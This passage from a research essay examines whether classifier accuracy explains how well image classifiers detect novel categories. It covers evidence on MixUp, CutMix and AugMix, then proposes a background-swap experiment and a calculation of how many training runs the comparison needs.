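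The results for individual categories also fit the accuracy explanation poorly. When cats were the withheld category, rotation prediction produced its smallest gain in accuracy (0.41 points) and its largest gain in average precision (15.06 points). The correlation between the two gains is −0.71 across all ten categories, but only −0.26 when cats are excluded. The negative sign may mean little, because accuracy has less room to rise when cats are withheld, but detection did not improve most in the cases where accuracy improved most.

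Jia, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation*, found a much larger divergence on TinyImageNet. They compared alterations that use one picture with alterations that combine two. AugMix, for example, blends several altered copies of one picture. CutMix pastes a piece of one picture into another, and MixUp blends two pictures. The table gives results for two of the seven networks they tested.

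| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 AUROC | VGG-13 accuracy | VGG-13 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.16% | 83.84% | 80.72% | 80.49% |
| AugMix | 86.28% | 83.92% | 83.86% | 81.70% |
| CutMix | 87.44% | 83.41% | 83.96% | 74.90% |
| MixUp | 86.62% | 83.13% | 83.08% | 73.00% |

CutMix and MixUp raised accuracy and lowered AUROC in all seven networks. With VGG-13, AugMix and CutMix led to almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differed by 6.8 points. CutOut, which hides a square in each picture much as Ahmed and Courville did, slightly improved both measures in every network, so hiding part of a picture does not generally harm detection.

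The training targets explain why combining pictures has this effect. If a picture is 60% dog and 40% cat, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives those two probabilities, which requires the dog logit to exceed the cat logit by only log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. For an ordinary dog picture, the target is 100% dog, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Jia and colleagues found that networks trained with CutMix had smaller features and logits, and that the size of the logits differed less between known and novel objects. Scores based on the logits therefore relied on a smaller difference to detect novel objects.

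This does not necessarily mean that the features had become less semantic. Krumpl and colleagues set a threshold on the maximum logit that accepted 95% of known pictures, then measured the share of novel plants wrongly accepted as known. That share rose from 30.62% with ordinary training to 57.70% with MixUp and 70.93% with CutMix. Detection was comparatively stable with scores based on distances or on more complex statistics of the features. The features evidently still contained much of the information about novelty, but it was harder to extract from the logits.

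Accuracy and the detection of novel categories can improve together. Jia and colleagues also trained networks to match the outputs of a second network that had not been trained on combined pictures. With this addition, a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix reached 88.04% accuracy and an AUROC of 84.10%, both higher than with ordinary training.

### What later tests of the correlation found

Krumpl and colleagues' study is the most thorough retest of the correlation between accuracy and AUROC, because their networks share one architecture and one training dataset. Averaged over all scores and test sets, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, AUROC fell slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08), and the correlation over the whole range was 0.04. The initial rise is mostly due to adversarial training, which lowers both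 accuracy and AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found stronger correlations because they compared different architectures or used only a few scores. They also mention that *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reported a negative correlation on large benchmarks, in a narrower set of classifiers related to outlier exposure. The four vision transformers that Krumpl and colleagues tested were more accurate than the ResNet-50s but no better at detection, although all four had been trained only on the 1,000 known categories.

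The AUROC of the five networks in the table varies considerably, even though their accuracies differ by less than 0.3 points.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training on labels | 77.37% | 6.53% | 79.02% |
| A modern recipe (timm A3) | 77.45% | 6.60% | 79.07% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 20.40% | 84.13% |
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen alterations) | 77.52% | 2.74% | 89.54% |
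| AugMix | 77.63% | 1.88% | 89.72% |

Accuracy cannot explain the AUROC differences of up to 10.7 points. Calibration does not explain them either, because the MixUp network had three times the calibration error of the first two networks but an AUROC about five points higher. However, the average AUROCs include results on digits, clothing and artificial pictures as well as novel objects in photographs, and the networks differed less on the hardest novel categories.

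The collection also includes networks trained to rely more on shape or on texture, which gives a rough indication of whether either helps with detection. The network trained to favour shape had an average AUROC of 88.26%, slightly below the 89.03% of the one trained to favour texture, although it was more accurate (76.31% against 75.31%). An ordinarily trained network in the collection had an AUROC of 88.90%, and one trained only on stylised pictures had an AUROC of 84.65%, with 60.22% accuracy. Relying more on shape brought no visible benefit here, but the AUROCs of the first three networks differ by less than a point, and each figure comes from a single network. It is also impossible to tell from these averages whether the shape-trained network stopped mistaking one furry animal for another.

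The arrangement of the features might explain the differences if accuracy does not. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured neural collapse in classifiers trained on four small-image datasets. The same novelty scores tended to work best for classifiers with similar patterns of collapse, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the training method. The association remained after they controlled for performance on the known categories.

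This finding concerns which score works best on a network, not how well the network supports detection overall. Neural collapse also does not measure semantic features, because collapsed features may represent either an object or its background. These studies weaken the claim that accuracy is enough, but they do not establish whether semantic features are the other factor that matters.

### An experiment that could refute the hypothesis

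A decisive experiment would vary how semantic the classifiers' features are while keeping their accuracy equal. Backgrounds are practical to manipulate because researchers can cut out objects and paste them onto other scenes. The following design combines background swaps with hold-out-class tests.

1. **Vary the strength of the intervention.** Every training picture gets a pasted background. At zero strength, the background comes from another picture of the same category. At full strength, it comes from a picture of any known category, chosen at random. In between, 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures get a random background. The cutting and pasting is the same throughout, so its traces cannot explain a difference.
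2. **Match the classifiers on accuracy.** The researchers give the more accurate group fewer training pictures or train it for less time, until both groups have the same accuracy on held-out known pictures. Either change may also affect the features, so they should try both and check that the conclusions agree. Accuracy under covariate shift should remain free to differ, because the hypothesis predicts that it will.
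3. **Measure the features separately.** A conflict test shows known objects on backgrounds typical of other known categories. The researchers record how often the classifier names the object and how often it names the category suggested by the background. They do this before they calculate any novelty scores.
4. **Measure detection with scores chosen in advance.** MSP and one distance-based score would do. In Krumpl and colleagues' analysis, the combination of training method and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC and the training method alone explained 10%, so a result from one score may not hold for another.
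5. **Estimate how much of the gain passes through the measured features.** A simple model is enough for this.

Let T be the strength of the intervention, from 0 to 1, S the percentage of conflict pictures for which the classifier names the object, and D the average precision at matched accuracy. The model is

S = s₀ + a·T

D = d₀ + b·S + c·T

and the total gain in detection at full strength is a·b + c. Suppose that full strength raises S from 50% to 80%, so a = 30, and that among classifiers trained at the same strength, each extra point of S goes with 0.1 points of average precision, so b = 0.1. If the total gain is 4 points, then 3 of them pass through the measured change in features and 1 comes from something else.

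This calculation assumes that no other property affects both S and D. For example, some runs might learn better features in general, which would raise both and make b too large. Changing the features directly is a stronger test. Researchers could find the direction in which a zero-strength classifier's features respond to the background and remove it without retraining. In the earlier model of cars and trucks, this would turn the background classifier's logit of 2s + 3n into 2s. If reliance on the background causes poor detection, removing this direction should improve detection.

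The table gives the four main outcomes.

| Features in the conflict test | Detection at equal accuracy | Account supported |
|---|---|---|
| More semantic | Better | The 2019 hypothesis, if most of the gain passes through the measured features |
| More semantic | No better | The accuracy explanation, if detection improves once accuracy can rise |
| Unchanged | Better | Some other effect of the training, such as larger logits for known objects |
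| Unchanged | No better | None, because the intervention did not change the features |

If a classifier used more semantic features but was no better at detecting novel categories, that would count against the hypothesis, at least for backgrounds and for the kind of novel category tested. If its accuracy also rose, the result would count against the accuracy explanation as well. Either conclusion requires a precise estimate of the change in detection. For example, a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 0.6 points would rule out a one-point gain, but an interval of −3 to 3 points would not.

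If semantic features improve detection partly by raising accuracy, matching on accuracy removes that part of their effect, so the researchers should also report the unmatched comparison. They could add a group in which accuracy rises but the features do not become more semantic, for instance by training it on more pictures with the original backgrounds.

### How many runs the comparison needs

Training the same network twice gives different results, because the initial weights and the order of the pictures are random. To detect a difference of δ between two groups of runs with a standard deviation of σ, each group needs approximately

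n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 results, the standard deviation between runs for a single withheld category ranged from 0.5 to 4.6 points, so 2 is a reasonable value. Detecting a difference of one point then takes about 63 runs per group. With three runs per group, the chance of detecting it is below 10%.

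Withheld categories also differ greatly in difficulty. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, average precision has a standard deviation of 11 points across the ten categories. If the two groups withheld categories chosen independently at random, detecting a one-point difference would take about 1,900 runs per group.

Pairing removes most of this variation. For each category, the researchers train one classifier with the intervention and one without it, then analyse the difference between the two. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the number of pairs is

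n_pairs = n × (1 − ρ)

so a comparison that needs 63 unpaired runs per group needs 32 pairs when ρ = 0.5 and 13 when ρ = 0.8. In Ahmed and Courville's results, the correlation across categories between average precision with and without rotation prediction was 0.93. Giving both classifiers in a pair the same initial weights and order of pictures may raise the correlation further.

Pairing cannot remove differences in how much each category benefits. The gains from rotation prediction had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across the CIFAR-10 categories, so estimating the average gain for categories in general to within a point or so would take about 170 categories. For the ten CIFAR-10 categories alone, the remaining uncertainty comes from the randomness of training, and seven pairs per category are enough.

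By this standard, Ahmed and Courville's CIFAR-10 gain is convincing. A paired analysis of the ten categories gives an average gain of 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 8.6. Their ImageNet gains are harder to judge. The spider group has only 18 runs with rotation prediction and 18 without, too few to reliably detect its gain of 1.7 points. Across all 43 ImageNet categories, the average gain is 1.0 point, based on 129 runs of each kind. This is about four standard errors from zero if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, but only about two if it is 4 points, which is closer to the standard deviation of 4.4 points they reported for the black widow.
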